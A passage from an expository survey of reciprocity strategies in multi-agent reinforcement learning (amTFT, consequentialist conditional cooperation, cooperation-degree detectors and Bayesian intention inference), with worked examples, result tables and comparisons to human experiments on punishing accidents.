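Averaging many rollouts removes the systematic error of a learned Q-function but introduces random error. Suppose the partner's total reward varies from one rollout to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points. With B = 50, the standard error of the debit is 3 × √(2/50) = 0.6, which is large compared with a theft worth 1. With B = 200 it falls to 0.3, but if each rollout lasts 20 steps, the agent has to simulate 8,000 steps for every real step.

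Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, ran into this problem when they implemented amTFT. Long rollouts made the debit so variable that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They therefore computed the debit without rollouts, comparing only the immediate rewards from the partner's action and the simulated cooperative action. They still used 20-step rollouts to set the punishment length.

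The change works in Coins because the thief gets the reward for a stolen coin immediately. But the agent no longer notices actions that benefit the partner only later, which amTFT was partly meant to catch. In Cleanup, for example, a partner who walks away from the river towards the apples earns nothing on that step, so the debit would be zero.

Stastny and colleagues also replaced the selfish punishment policy with one trained to minimise the partner's reward. Their tests included cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins, amTFT agents typically cooperated in cross-play, which supports Lerer and Peysakhovich's assumption that one agent's way of cooperating is compatible with another's. Cross-play went much worse in games where the players could reasonably disagree about how to divide the gains.

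### Results in Coins and the Pong game

Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote that their agent "cooperates with itself, is robust against defectors, and incentivizes cooperation from its partner", and SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC measure these three claims in turn. They trained 100 sets of policies for Coins and 18 for the Pong Player's Dilemma, and then played 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. The Coins scores were:

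| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger, comparing actions | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Two amTFT agents earn 63 points each, only 5 fewer than two unconditional cooperators, so punishment echoes between them must have been rare or short. Against a constant defector, amTFT earns −14 points a game, which is 16 fewer than a second defector would earn but better than the unconditional cooperator's −56. amTFT keeps losing points because it returns to cooperation after every punishment, and the defector then takes its coins until W reaches the threshold again.

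Of the four strategies, only amTFT has a positive IncentC. A partner earns 33 more points by always cooperating with it than by always defecting. If a constant cooperator earns 63 to 68 points with an amTFT agent, a constant defector earns 30 to 35. That is much less than the 109 it would earn with an unconditional cooperator but much more than the 2 it would earn with another defector, so a defector still benefits from amTFT's forgiveness.

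Grim trigger scores no better than the constant defector because two cooperators rarely match each other's moves for long. If they pick the same action 95% of the time, their chance of matching for 100 steps in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Even at 99% agreement, it is only 37%. Grim trigger's IncentC is poor because a partner that always cooperates soon triggers the punishment by accident and then spends the rest of the game cooperating with a defector.

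Grim trigger and amTFT differ in two ways, so comparing them does not isolate the benefit of judging actions by their value. Grim trigger compares actions and never forgives, while amTFT compares values and forgives after k steps. An agent that compared actions but punished only briefly would have recovered from some of its false alarms, so some of the 61-point gap in SelfMatch must come from forgiveness. Still, the collapse of grim trigger shows that literal matching produces many false alarms even in a game as simple as Coins.

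The Pong results are less certain. The main text reports a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5 for amTFT, against −18 and −14 for unconditional cooperation. But the same measures for amTFT are about −4 and 0 when calculated from the appendix's table of every strategy's average score against every other. The captions of the two appendix tables are also swapped, so they can only be told apart by the size of the scores, which reach 109 in Coins and are far smaller in Pong.

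On both sets of figures, amTFT is much harder to exploit than an unconditional cooperator. The discrepancy matters more for IncentC, because at 2.5 a partner does slightly better by cooperating than by defecting, while at 0 it does equally well either way. The evidence that amTFT gives partners an incentive to cooperate therefore comes mainly from Coins.

All these scores come from partners that play fixed policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new learner against amTFT, and they proved a theorem about when a partner's best response to amTFT is to cooperate.

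### Doing without the partner's rewards

To compute a debit, the agent has to know what each outcome is worth to its partner. Stastny and colleagues point out that amTFT needs the partner's reward function during play as well as in training, and that players may have reasons to misreport their preferences. The agent also needs a simulator of the game or a very accurate Q-function. Later researchers have tried to keep amTFT's central idea of judging actions by their consequences while dropping some of these requirements.

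*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) introduced agents called Reciprocators, which learn from experience how a partner's actions usually affect rewards. They compare results with learned counterfactual baselines, which estimate what the reward would otherwise have been. If the baseline adjusted after every episode, a partner could defect steadily until defection looked normal and the Reciprocator stopped reacting to it. Reciprocators therefore train their baselines on data from many past episodes and update them only periodically. amTFT avoids this manipulation by fixing its cooperative standard before the game.

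Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, kept amTFT's switch between two policies but removed the need for access to the partner's rewards and for separate training in advance. Their agent learns a Q-function for its own reward that takes both players' actions as input. It also learns a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. The agent estimates what an outcome is worth to the partner by swapping the two players' places in its own Q-function.

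In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting on a cooperator earns 4, an agent that considers cooperating and predicts that its partner will defect estimates the partner's payoff as 4, because that is what the agent itself would earn by defecting on a cooperator. The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own value plus a multiple of this estimate, while the defecting policy subtracts a multiple of it. The defecting policy therefore actively harms the partner, whereas the original amTFT punishes by acting selfishly. Swapping roles in this way requires the two players to have the same actions and the same kind of payoffs, though the sizes of the payoffs can differ.

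The switch also uses only the agent's own Q-function. At each step, the agent calculates how much lower its expected payoff is after the partner's actual action than it would be if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy. The estimate of the partner's payoff cancels out of this comparison because it depends on the partner's predicted action. The agent adds each shortfall to a running total that never falls below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for K steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

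The switch therefore responds to the agent's loss, whereas amTFT responds to the partner's gain. In the game just described, the agent gets 3 points from mutual cooperation and 0 from cooperating with a defector. When the partner defects, the agent loses 3 points and the partner gains 1, so the agent's running total rises by about 3, whereas amTFT's would rise by 1. The agent will also punish a partner that harms it without benefiting, which amTFT overlooks. But the punishment needed to outweigh the partner's gain can't be calculated from the agent's loss, so the designer has to choose K by trial and error.

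Keeping the total from falling below zero stops a partner from using earlier generous acts to offset a later defection. It also means that in a long enough game, chance variation will carry the total past any threshold, even if that variation averages out to zero.

Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a partner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on its own reward alone. They used three repeated games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best together but a lone hunter loses out, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a number and the lower one wins a bonus. One version of the agent had fixed policies from earlier self-play, and another learned its policies while playing. The combined reward per round at the end of training was:

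| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with the pre-trained agent | PPO with the learning agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The agent needed the switch to avoid being exploited. When Morri and colleagues removed it and the agent cooperated unconditionally, the agent earned 0.7 a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its PPO partner earned 3.7.

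They also used CleanUp-Lite, a version of Cleanup for two players on a 4×5 grid, in which agents can zap each other out of play for five rounds. The switch did not clearly help. Two PPO agents earned 14 points between them, PPO with the switching agent earned 16, and PPO with the unconditional cooperator earned 18, with margins of error of up to 5 points over five runs. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training and the unconditional cooperator about 31,000. The PPO partner cleaned more dirt on average with the switching agent than with the unconditional cooperator, but it collected fewer apples. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation is less useful when the players mainly need to divide the work.

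The strong results come from games in which a defection is a single recognisable move, and tit-for-tat can already handle such games. CleanUp-Lite was the only test in which the agent had to work out whether its partner was cooperating, and the switch brought no clear gain there. Morri and colleagues did not compare their method with amTFT, so their experiments do not show whether an agent can detect defection as well from its own losses as from its partner's gains.

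## Judging by results: consequentialist conditional cooperation

An amTFT agent must see each of its partner's actions and forecast what it will lead to. In October 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), a strategy for games where this is impossible or takes too much computation. A CCC agent bases its choice only on the reward it has received so far. It cooperates if that reward is about what it would have received with a cooperative partner, and defects if the reward is clearly lower.

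Ideally, an agent would use all its observations to compute the probability that its partner is cooperating, but this is often too slow to be practical. The agent's own reward is simpler evidence. It is always available, even when the partner is out of sight, and it will eventually fall if the partner keeps exploiting the agent.

### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea in a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Each side is a 5×5 grid, and neither agent can see the other's side. Fish appear at random as young fish and mature as they swim to the other side. An agent catches a fish by walking over it and gets 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. An agent cooperates by not catching the young fish on its own side.

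Suppose one fish starts on each side and the agents catch every fish they want. If both leave the young fish alone, each catches one mature fish and gets 3 points. If only one agent takes its young fish, it gets 4 points and the other gets 0. If both take their young fish, each gets 1. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma.

amTFT wouldn't work in Fishery, because the agent would never see whether its partner had taken a young fish. But an agent can count the mature fish that reach it. A shortage could mean that the partner is catching fish young or that few happened to appear on the far side, but over a long game the luck averages out.

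### The long-run rule

CCC compares the agent's average reward per step with a threshold:

threshold = (1 − α) × ρ_CC + α × ρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average reward when it cooperates with a defector. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how lenient the agent is. The agent follows its cooperative policy while its average reward is above the threshold and its defecting policy otherwise. Both policies come from the same two self-play runs that amTFT uses.

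In the simplified lake, ρ_CC is 3 points per pair of fish and ρ_CD is 0. With α at 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. The agent's long-run behaviour then depends on how many of its own young fish the partner takes:

| Young fish the partner takes | Agent's average if it always cooperated | Young fish the agent takes in response | Partner's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.00 | None | 3.00 |
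| 4% | 2.88 | None | 3.04 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 15% | 2.65 |
| All | 0 | All | 1.00 |

The third row shows how the rule scales the punishment. The agent's average includes the young fish it takes, so it takes just enough of them to bring the average back to 2.85. Each one deprives the partner of a mature fish worth 3 points, so the partner ends up worse off than if it had cooperated. In the second row, the partner takes too little to bring the agent's average down to the threshold, so the partner keeps a small gain. The setting α is roughly the share of the time a partner can defect without triggering punishment.

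The rule works only if the average reward converges. Peysakhovich and Lerer assume reward ergodicity, meaning that any pair of policies produces a fixed long-run reward rate regardless of the starting state. A game in which one player can permanently empty a lake violates this assumption. If a lasting but unknown condition multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor, they suggest that the agent use the difference or ratio between the two rewards instead, which requires knowing its partner's reward.

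### Thresholds for a game of limited length

In a short game, a cooperative partner can leave the agent below its long-run average by chance. Starting positions also matter, and the partner's cooperative policy may differ a little from the one that the agent trained with. The practical version of CCC therefore uses simulated games to find out how much a cooperator's results vary:

1. The agent simulates a batch of games between two cooperators and a batch between a cooperator and a defector. Peysakhovich and Lerer used 32 of each.
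2. At each step, it finds the total reward that a fraction q of the cooperative games have failed to exceed. With q at 0.1, this is the tenth percentile.
3. It also takes the average total of the exploited cooperators at that step.
4. The threshold is (1 − α) times the percentile plus α times the exploited average.
5. If the agent's own total is below the threshold, it defects on that step. Otherwise it cooperates.

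Suppose that after 100 steps the median cooperative game has given the agent 60 points, the tenth percentile is 50, and exploited cooperators average 5. The table shows what three pairs of settings do with an agent that has 52 points because of bad luck with a cooperator, and with one that has 40 points because its partner often defects:

| Settings | Threshold | Unlucky, with 52 points | Cheated, with 40 points |
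| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q = 0.1, α = 0.05 | 47.75 | Cooperates | Defects |
| q = 0.5, α = 0.05 | 57.25 | Defects (false alarm) | Defects |
| q = 0.1, α = 0.3 | 36.5 | Cooperates | Cooperates (miss) |

Raising q raises the threshold, which causes more false alarms and fewer misses, while raising α lowers the threshold and has the opposite effect. The choice of q matters most early in the game. As the game goes on, random variation averages out, the per-step percentile approaches ρ_CC, and the practical rule becomes the long-run rule.

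With q at 0.1, up to a tenth of cooperative games will be below the threshold at any given step, and a larger share will fall below it at some point. These false alarms tend to correct themselves if the partner keeps cooperating, because defecting on a cooperator raises the agent's reward and soon brings it back above the threshold.

That correction can fail when cooperation takes time to carry out. Peysakhovich and Lerer imagine a game where cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching between the two stays in the middle and earns nothing. They propose two thresholds, a lower one at which the agent stops cooperating and a higher one at which it starts again, so that it follows each policy for longer.

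### Making amends

A partner can shorten its punishment by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". In Pong, the partner can do this by letting the ball past. Suppose it is late in a game with the settings in the first row above. Two cooperators would have about 0 points each, and an exploited cooperator about −24, so the threshold is −1.2. If the partner has scored three times, the agent has −6 points. The partner can restore cooperation by letting five balls past, which raises the agent's score to −1. The partner loses 10 points by doing this, after gaining 3 from its own scoring.

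The partner of an amTFT agent has no such option, because the punishment has a fixed length. But that punishment also ends by itself, and CCC's may not. If two CCC agents both fall below their thresholds, each keeps earning only the mutual defection reward. In the simplified lake that is 1 point per pair of fish, far below 2.85, so neither average recovers unless one of the agents acts generously, which no CCC rule tells it to do.

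Newer experiments with large language models let agents pay compensation of their own accord. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told two copies of the same model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended. Each copy could apologise and take over some of the other's penalty points, and then chose its next move. These are the results where the first copy had defected on a cooperator:

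| Model | Trials in which the defector paid | Mutual cooperation after payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Claude returned to mutual cooperation more often when the defector apologised without paying, in 9 of 16 trials. The models chose whether to pay, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the payment. They do show that a language model may take compensation and then defect. A CCC agent, by contrast, resumes cooperation whenever the payment is large enough, because its switch depends only on that.

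### Results in Fishery and Coins

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents in Fishery under each reward scheme, for 40,000 games. The selfish agents learned to catch every fish, and the agents that shared rewards learned to leave the young ones. Training methods that estimate the value of each state failed to produce cooperators, probably because an agent sees the same empty water whether it has eaten a young fish or let it swim away, although the two situations are worth very different amounts to the pair.

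In 22 matches against fixed partners, CCC agents quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them and kept cooperating with cooperators. The main test was a tournament of 1,000-step games in which agents met partners they had never trained with. CCC did well against itself, lost little to defectors and made cooperation the better choice for its partner.

In Coins, where both agents can see everything, CCC did about as well as amTFT. The board was 8×8, larger than in the amTFT experiments, so the scores are not comparable with those reported earlier.

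### Pong and Risky Pong

The Pong Player's Dilemma allows a closer comparison because Peysakhovich and Lerer reused the 18 pairs of policies trained for the amTFT experiments. They also introduced a variant, Risky Pong. In the ordinary game, a player who concedes a point always loses 2. In Risky Pong, the player loses 2/p with probability p and otherwise loses nothing. With p at 0.1, the player loses 20 one time in ten. The average loss is still 2, so the policies trained for the ordinary game remain suitable.

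| Strategy | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC | Risky: SelfMatch | Risky: Safety | Risky: IncentC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC scores slightly better than amTFT on all three measures and takes much less computation to run. The main text and appendix of the original amTFT paper gave conflicting values for amTFT's IncentC in Pong, and the new figure of 2.6 supports the one in the main text.

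In Risky Pong, CCC's Safety falls to −12.2 and its IncentC to −5.7, so defectors can exploit it and a partner does better by defecting than by cooperating. Here a conceded point reduces the agent's reward only one time in ten. After ten conceded points, there is still a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance that the agent has lost nothing. Judging by the unconditional cooperator's scores, it concedes 12 to 15 points per game against a defector. At that rate, between 20% and 30% of games would end before the agent lost anything. When a loss does appear, much of the game is often over. Changing q or α would not help, because until the first loss the agent's rewards are the same as they would be with a cooperator.

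An amTFT agent sees the ball go past, and its simulations show that such a shot is worth a point to the partner, so its Safety and IncentC remain good, but its SelfMatch is poor. Two amTFT agents average −3.6 in Risky Pong, which is closer to the −5.8 of two defectors than to the −0.7 of two cooperators. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention that amTFT needs large batches of rollouts in this game. The score is probably low because a few simulated losses of 20 points distort the estimated debits and cause false alarms. Randomness in the rewards therefore leads CCC to miss defectors and probably leads amTFT to punish cooperators.

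### What each kind of evidence requires

Peysakhovich and Lerer call amTFT an intention-based strategy, because it evaluates an action when the partner chooses it, before the results are known. The main differences are as follows:

| | Judging actions (amTFT) | Judging results (CCC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent must see | Every action of its partner | Its own rewards |
| What it must know | The partner's rewards, and how each action will turn out | What it usually earns with a cooperator and with a defector |
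| Simulation | After every action, during play | Can all take place before the game |
| Time to detect a defector | As soon as the debits pass the threshold | Until the losses outweigh ordinary luck |
| Requirement on the game | Fully visible | Reward settles to a steady average |

The time CCC needs to detect a defector depends on how random the rewards are. The harm from defection grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. If the standard deviation of the rewards doubles, detection takes about four times as long. In Risky Pong, each conceded point reduces the agent's reward by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. After nine conceded points, the total loss has an expected value of 18 and a standard deviation of 18.

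CCC has an advantage over amTFT when a partner does harm without profiting from it. amTFT does not detect such harm, but CCC responds because the agent's own reward falls. However, CCC will also punish a cooperative partner for a run of bad luck or for harm the partner could not have prevented.

### How people treat accidents

People also punish accidents. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) asked one player to divide $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave everything to the roller, another usually split the money evenly, and the third usually gave everything to the other player, but any die could produce any of these results. For each combination of die and result, the other player decided in advance how much to add to or subtract from the roller's payoff, up to $9 either way and at no cost.

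Of 30 responders, five gave the same response in every case. Of the other 25, 11 considered only the result, 14 considered both the result and the die, and none considered only the die. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with a fair one, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with the fair die. Part of the result's effect came from a wish to even out the money, since even when the roller had no choice of die, responders gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after a fair one. This was only about half the effect seen when the roller had some control.

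Peysakhovich and Lerer use a simplified version of this game to show how the two strategies differ. A CCC agent would treat an unfair split as defection whichever die the partner rolled, while an amTFT agent would consider only which die the partner rolled. Peysakhovich and Lerer take the experiment as evidence that people rely on social rules of thumb, which work well in many situations but not all.

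Cushman and colleagues conjecture that punishing accidents is a habit formed in repeated dealings, where it can teach a careless partner to take more care. It also protects against partners who lie about their intentions. But Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, found a different pattern in repeated play. Their subjects played Prisoner's Dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 7/8, and the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Some subjects could see both the partner's intended move and its actual move. More than two thirds of these used strategies that ignored the actual move, and they cooperated about as often as people in games without errors.

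The other subjects used results in different ways. When cooperation brought a small benefit, about 15% of subjects counted a move as cooperative only if the partner had both intended to cooperate and done so. When the benefit was larger, about 19% retaliated only if the partner had both intended to defect and done so.

These results weaken the idea that repeated play by itself teaches people to punish accidents, at least when they can see intentions directly. Most agents cannot see intentions directly. An amTFT agent has to infer them from a forecast, and a CCC agent in Fishery has no direct evidence of them.

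### Inferring intentions from results

Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that agents would need to combine both kinds of evidence. One way is to infer what the partner intended from what happened. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built such an agent for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player's intended move may flip by accident. The agent knows how often this happens and learns from experience how its partner tends to respond. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether a defection was deliberate.

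Suppose that one move in ten flips. If the agent was 95% sure that its partner meant to cooperate and then sees a defection, the probability that it was an accident is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68.

If the agent had been only 85% sure, the same calculation would have given 0.39, and the agent would have concluded that the partner probably meant to defect. The agent's forgiveness therefore depends on the partner's record, whereas CCC applies the same fixed threshold to every partner.

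Over 5,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, this agent did better than a similar agent that ignored the possibility of errors, until the noise reached about 25%. At that level, the two did equally well. The comparison somewhat favours the first agent, because only it knew the true error rate.

When two copies of the agent played each other, they cooperated more than their simpler rivals at 5% noise. But between 10% and 15% noise, mutual cooperation collapsed to about a quarter of rounds. The agents could still tell accidents from deliberate defections. However, accidents had led to some real retaliation, which each agent correctly identified as deliberate and retaliated against in turn.

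Mahadew and Shock's agent also needs a game with only two moves where it sees every move its partner makes. It could not play Fishery, where the only sign of a defection is a mature fish that never arrives.

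## Estimating how cooperative a partner is

An amTFT agent adds up its partner's gains, and a CCC agent compares its own reward with a threshold. In 2018, Wang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate from a partner's play how cooperative it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then built an agent that sets its own degree of cooperation to match that estimate.

They used a scale because partners in complex games can defect a little or a lot. They also assumed that the agent sees only images of the screen and has no record of its partner's actions or rewards, so it cannot compute a debit. The designer therefore has to solve the problem of recognising cooperation separately from that of deciding how to respond to it.

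### Building the detector

The method has five steps, and only the last takes place during play:

1. Train a cooperative and a defecting policy. In the simplest version, each agent's training reward is its own reward plus a weight times its partner's. A weight of 0 produces a selfish policy, and a larger weight produces a more cooperative one.
2. Mix the two policies to get the degrees in between. Suppose that in some position the cooperative policy steps left with probability 0.9 and the defecting policy with probability 0.1. A policy of degree 0.6 then steps left with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.
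3. Record games in which the partner uses one of the two original policies. Label the cooperative ones 1 and the defecting ones 0.
4. Train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of images and keeps a memory of the earlier ones, to predict the label. Its output serves as the detected degree of cooperation.
5. During play, run the network on the latest images and average the result with earlier estimates. Then play the mixed policy whose degree is slightly higher than that average.

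Mixing saves computation, since training a separate policy for every degree would be too expensive.

The small addition in step 5 lets two agents escape mutual defection. Suppose both start at 0, the addition is 0.05 and the estimates are exact. Each agent sees a partner at 0 and moves to 0.05, then sees a partner at 0.05 and moves to 0.10, and both cooperate fully after 20 updates. If the partner always defects, the agent never goes above 0.05.

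### Results in Apple-Pear and Fruit Gathering

In Apple-Pear, one agent gets 1 point for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other agent gets the reverse. Each step subtracts 0.01 points. A cooperator collects only its preferred fruit, and a defector collects both. In Fruit Gathering, both agents get 1 point per apple and can fire a beam. Two hits remove an agent from play for 20 frames, so defecting means firing often.

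Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a workshop version of the same work, give the highest and lowest average rewards across all pairings of policies. These imply roughly the following payoffs for each player:

| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
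| Apple-Pear | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Fruit Gathering | 78.5 | 75.6 | 118 | 36 |

Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but in Fruit Gathering mutual cooperation scores only 4% higher than mutual defection. In Coins, the corresponding scores were 68 and 2. Fruit Gathering is therefore a poor test of whether reciprocity is beneficial. If payoffs rise linearly with the degree of cooperation, a constant defector scores about 75.6 + 42.5 × *g* against an agent that plays at degree *g*. This exceeds the mutual cooperation score of 78.5 once *g* is above 0.07, so the addition in step 5 must be very small. In Apple-Pear, the addition could be above 0.5.

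Wang and colleagues trained the detector only on full cooperators and full defectors, then tested it on partners with cooperation degrees from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In both games, its output rose almost linearly with the true degree. It used sequences of 3 to 8 images in Apple-Pear and 40 to 70 in Fruit Gathering. Because the output also depended on the agent's own policy, they fitted a separate correction line for each policy the agent might use. They describe the accuracy as high but report no false-alarm or miss rates.

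Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation from every starting point, including mutual defection. This took only a few episodes in Apple-Pear, where even a defector often goes for its preferred fruit first and so looks cooperative. It took longer in Fruit Gathering, where an agent that keeps firing leads the other to defect too.

In another test, the partner switched between full cooperation and full defection, every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. The agent's estimates were less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because the partner could change again before the agent had adjusted. In Fruit Gathering, each new estimate counts for 2% of the running average, so the average takes about 34 steps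 to move halfway to a new value.

This test shows that the agent can follow changes in its partner's behavior, but not that doing so increases its reward, because the partner switched on a fixed schedule whatever the agent did. Against such a partner, constant defection earns the most in any Prisoner's Dilemma.

Wang and colleagues stress that the degrees are only a ranking. A policy of degree 0.6 is more cooperative than one of degree 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative. So an agent that matches its partner's degree may give up much more, or much less, than its partner does. Mixing policies also works better in some games than in others. In Fruit Gathering, a half-and-half policy fires less often than a defector. In a game like Peysakhovich and Lerer's example of the two sides of a room, it would move back and forth in the middle.

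### Inferring intentions from a plan

The network needs labelled recordings from every new game. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) had already introduced a model that doesn't need them, because it uses the game's rules to work out how a cooperator and a competitor would each play.

They used grid games like those of Munoz de Cote and Littman. Each player has a goal square worth 10 points, and every attempted move costs 1. The players move at the same time and the round ends when either reaches its goal, so both earn the 10 points only if they arrive on the same turn. In one game, the players' shortest routes collide in the middle. If both go round the sides, each gets 7. If one takes the middle while the other goes round, the first gets 8 and the other loses 1. If both try to take the middle, each gets 4.

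The model contains two ways of planning:

- In the cooperative plan, a player imagines a single controller that moves both players to maximise a weighted sum of their scores, and then plays its own part.
- In the competitive plan, a player maximises its own score on the assumption that the other heads for its goal and ignores everyone else.

Each plan gives a probability for every move, so the model can apply Bayes' rule to what the partner does. Suppose the partner steps aside, which has a probability of 0.8 under the cooperative plan and 0.2 under the competitive one. If the two intentions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the partner is cooperating is now 0.8. A second move with the same probabilities raises it to 0.94. A move that is equally likely under both plans leaves it unchanged. The agent can then play tit-for-tat with intentions by matching its own plan to the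 one it infers.

The model also learns how a pair divides its gains. In one game, one player has to walk around the other, so one gets 7 points and the other gets 9. If the same player has gone around before, the model shifts the weights in the sum and expects that player to do it again.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with people, who played one of four games for 30 rounds with the same partner. About 50 pairs played each game. For each pair, the model used the earlier rounds to predict whether both players would reach their goals in the next one. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual rates of joint success across pairs, for the full model and for versions with only one plan:

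| Game | Full model | Competitive plan only | Cooperative plan only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination game 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination game 2 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Social dilemma 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Social dilemma 2 | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The model can account for behaviour in the dilemmas, where some pairs settled into cooperation and others into conflict, only if it includes both plans. But the correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule predicting that each pair would repeat its last result would also match the pair's overall rate almost exactly. The predicted and actual rates could differ by only about one round in 30. The comparison does not include such a rule, so it does not show whether people infer intentions the way the model does.

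### Acting on the estimate

An agent may use its estimate of how cooperative its partner is to exploit that partner. Wang and colleagues decided against having their agent play the best response to the detected policy, because they wanted it to cooperate with cooperators. Mahadew and Shock's agent, which maximised its own payoff, learned to exploit Pavlov as soon as there was any noise. It defected every round and earned an average of 3 points, the same as from mutual cooperation. It found this strategy more slowly than a simpler agent did, because it treated its partner as cooperative for longer.

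*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) separated the effect of learning how a partner behaves from the effect of giving weight to its payoffs. In its simulations, agents that gave little weight to their partners' payoffs mostly failed to cooperate, even after learning that their partner was cooperative. When the weight was high, cooperation was near its maximum whether or not the agents learned how their partners behaved.

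In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) introduced the Bayesian Reciprocator (unrelated to the Reciprocators of 2024), an agent that weights its partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner follows the same rule. If it can give up 1 point to give its partner 3, it does so when its belief is above one third, because three times the belief then exceeds 1. The belief starts at one half, so the agent begins by cooperating. As the belief rises, the agent is willing to give up more points for the same benefit to its partner.

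In simulated populations where successful strategies spread, selfish players did best when pairs met for fewer than three rounds. From three rounds on, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type. Every round was a new game with different payoffs, so the agent could not rely on a fixed "cooperate" move.

### Base rates

An agent should trust a report of defection less when defectors are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of defectors and wrongly flags 10% of cooperators, and one partner in ten defects. Out of 100 partners, it flags 9 of the 10 defectors and 9 of the 90 cooperators, so half of the partners it flags are cooperators.

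| Defectors per 1,000 partners | Defectors flagged | Cooperators flagged | Share of flagged partners who cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |

The mix of examples used to train a detector acts as its assumption about how common defectors are. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 cooperative and 2,000 defecting sequences of each length for Fruit Gathering. If a network trained on such an even mix gives a 90% probability of defection, but only one partner in ten defects, the correct probability is 50%. A designer who knows the true rate can make this correction by multiplying the network's odds, here 9 to 1, by the true odds of meeting a defector, here 1 to 9.

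Waiting for a second flag also reduces false alarms. If the errors are independent, a second check on the 18 flagged partners in the first example flags 8.1 defectors and 0.9 cooperators on average. False alarms fall from 9 to 0.9 per 100 partners, while misses rise only from 1 to 1.9. But errors are often not independent. For example, a cooperator with an unusual style of play may look like a defector every time.

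The agents' own punishments can also change the base rate, as they did when cooperation collapsed between two copies of Mahadew and Shock's agent. Each copy learned how often its partner still intended to cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation. The learned rate fell from 91% at 10% noise to 76% at 15%. The chance that a partner would intend to cooperate in all five rounds that the agents planned ahead fell from 61% to 26%. Even at 15% noise, a test that allowed up to two defections in five rounds would have passed 97% of cooperators and only 3% of defectors.

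### Partners unlike those in training

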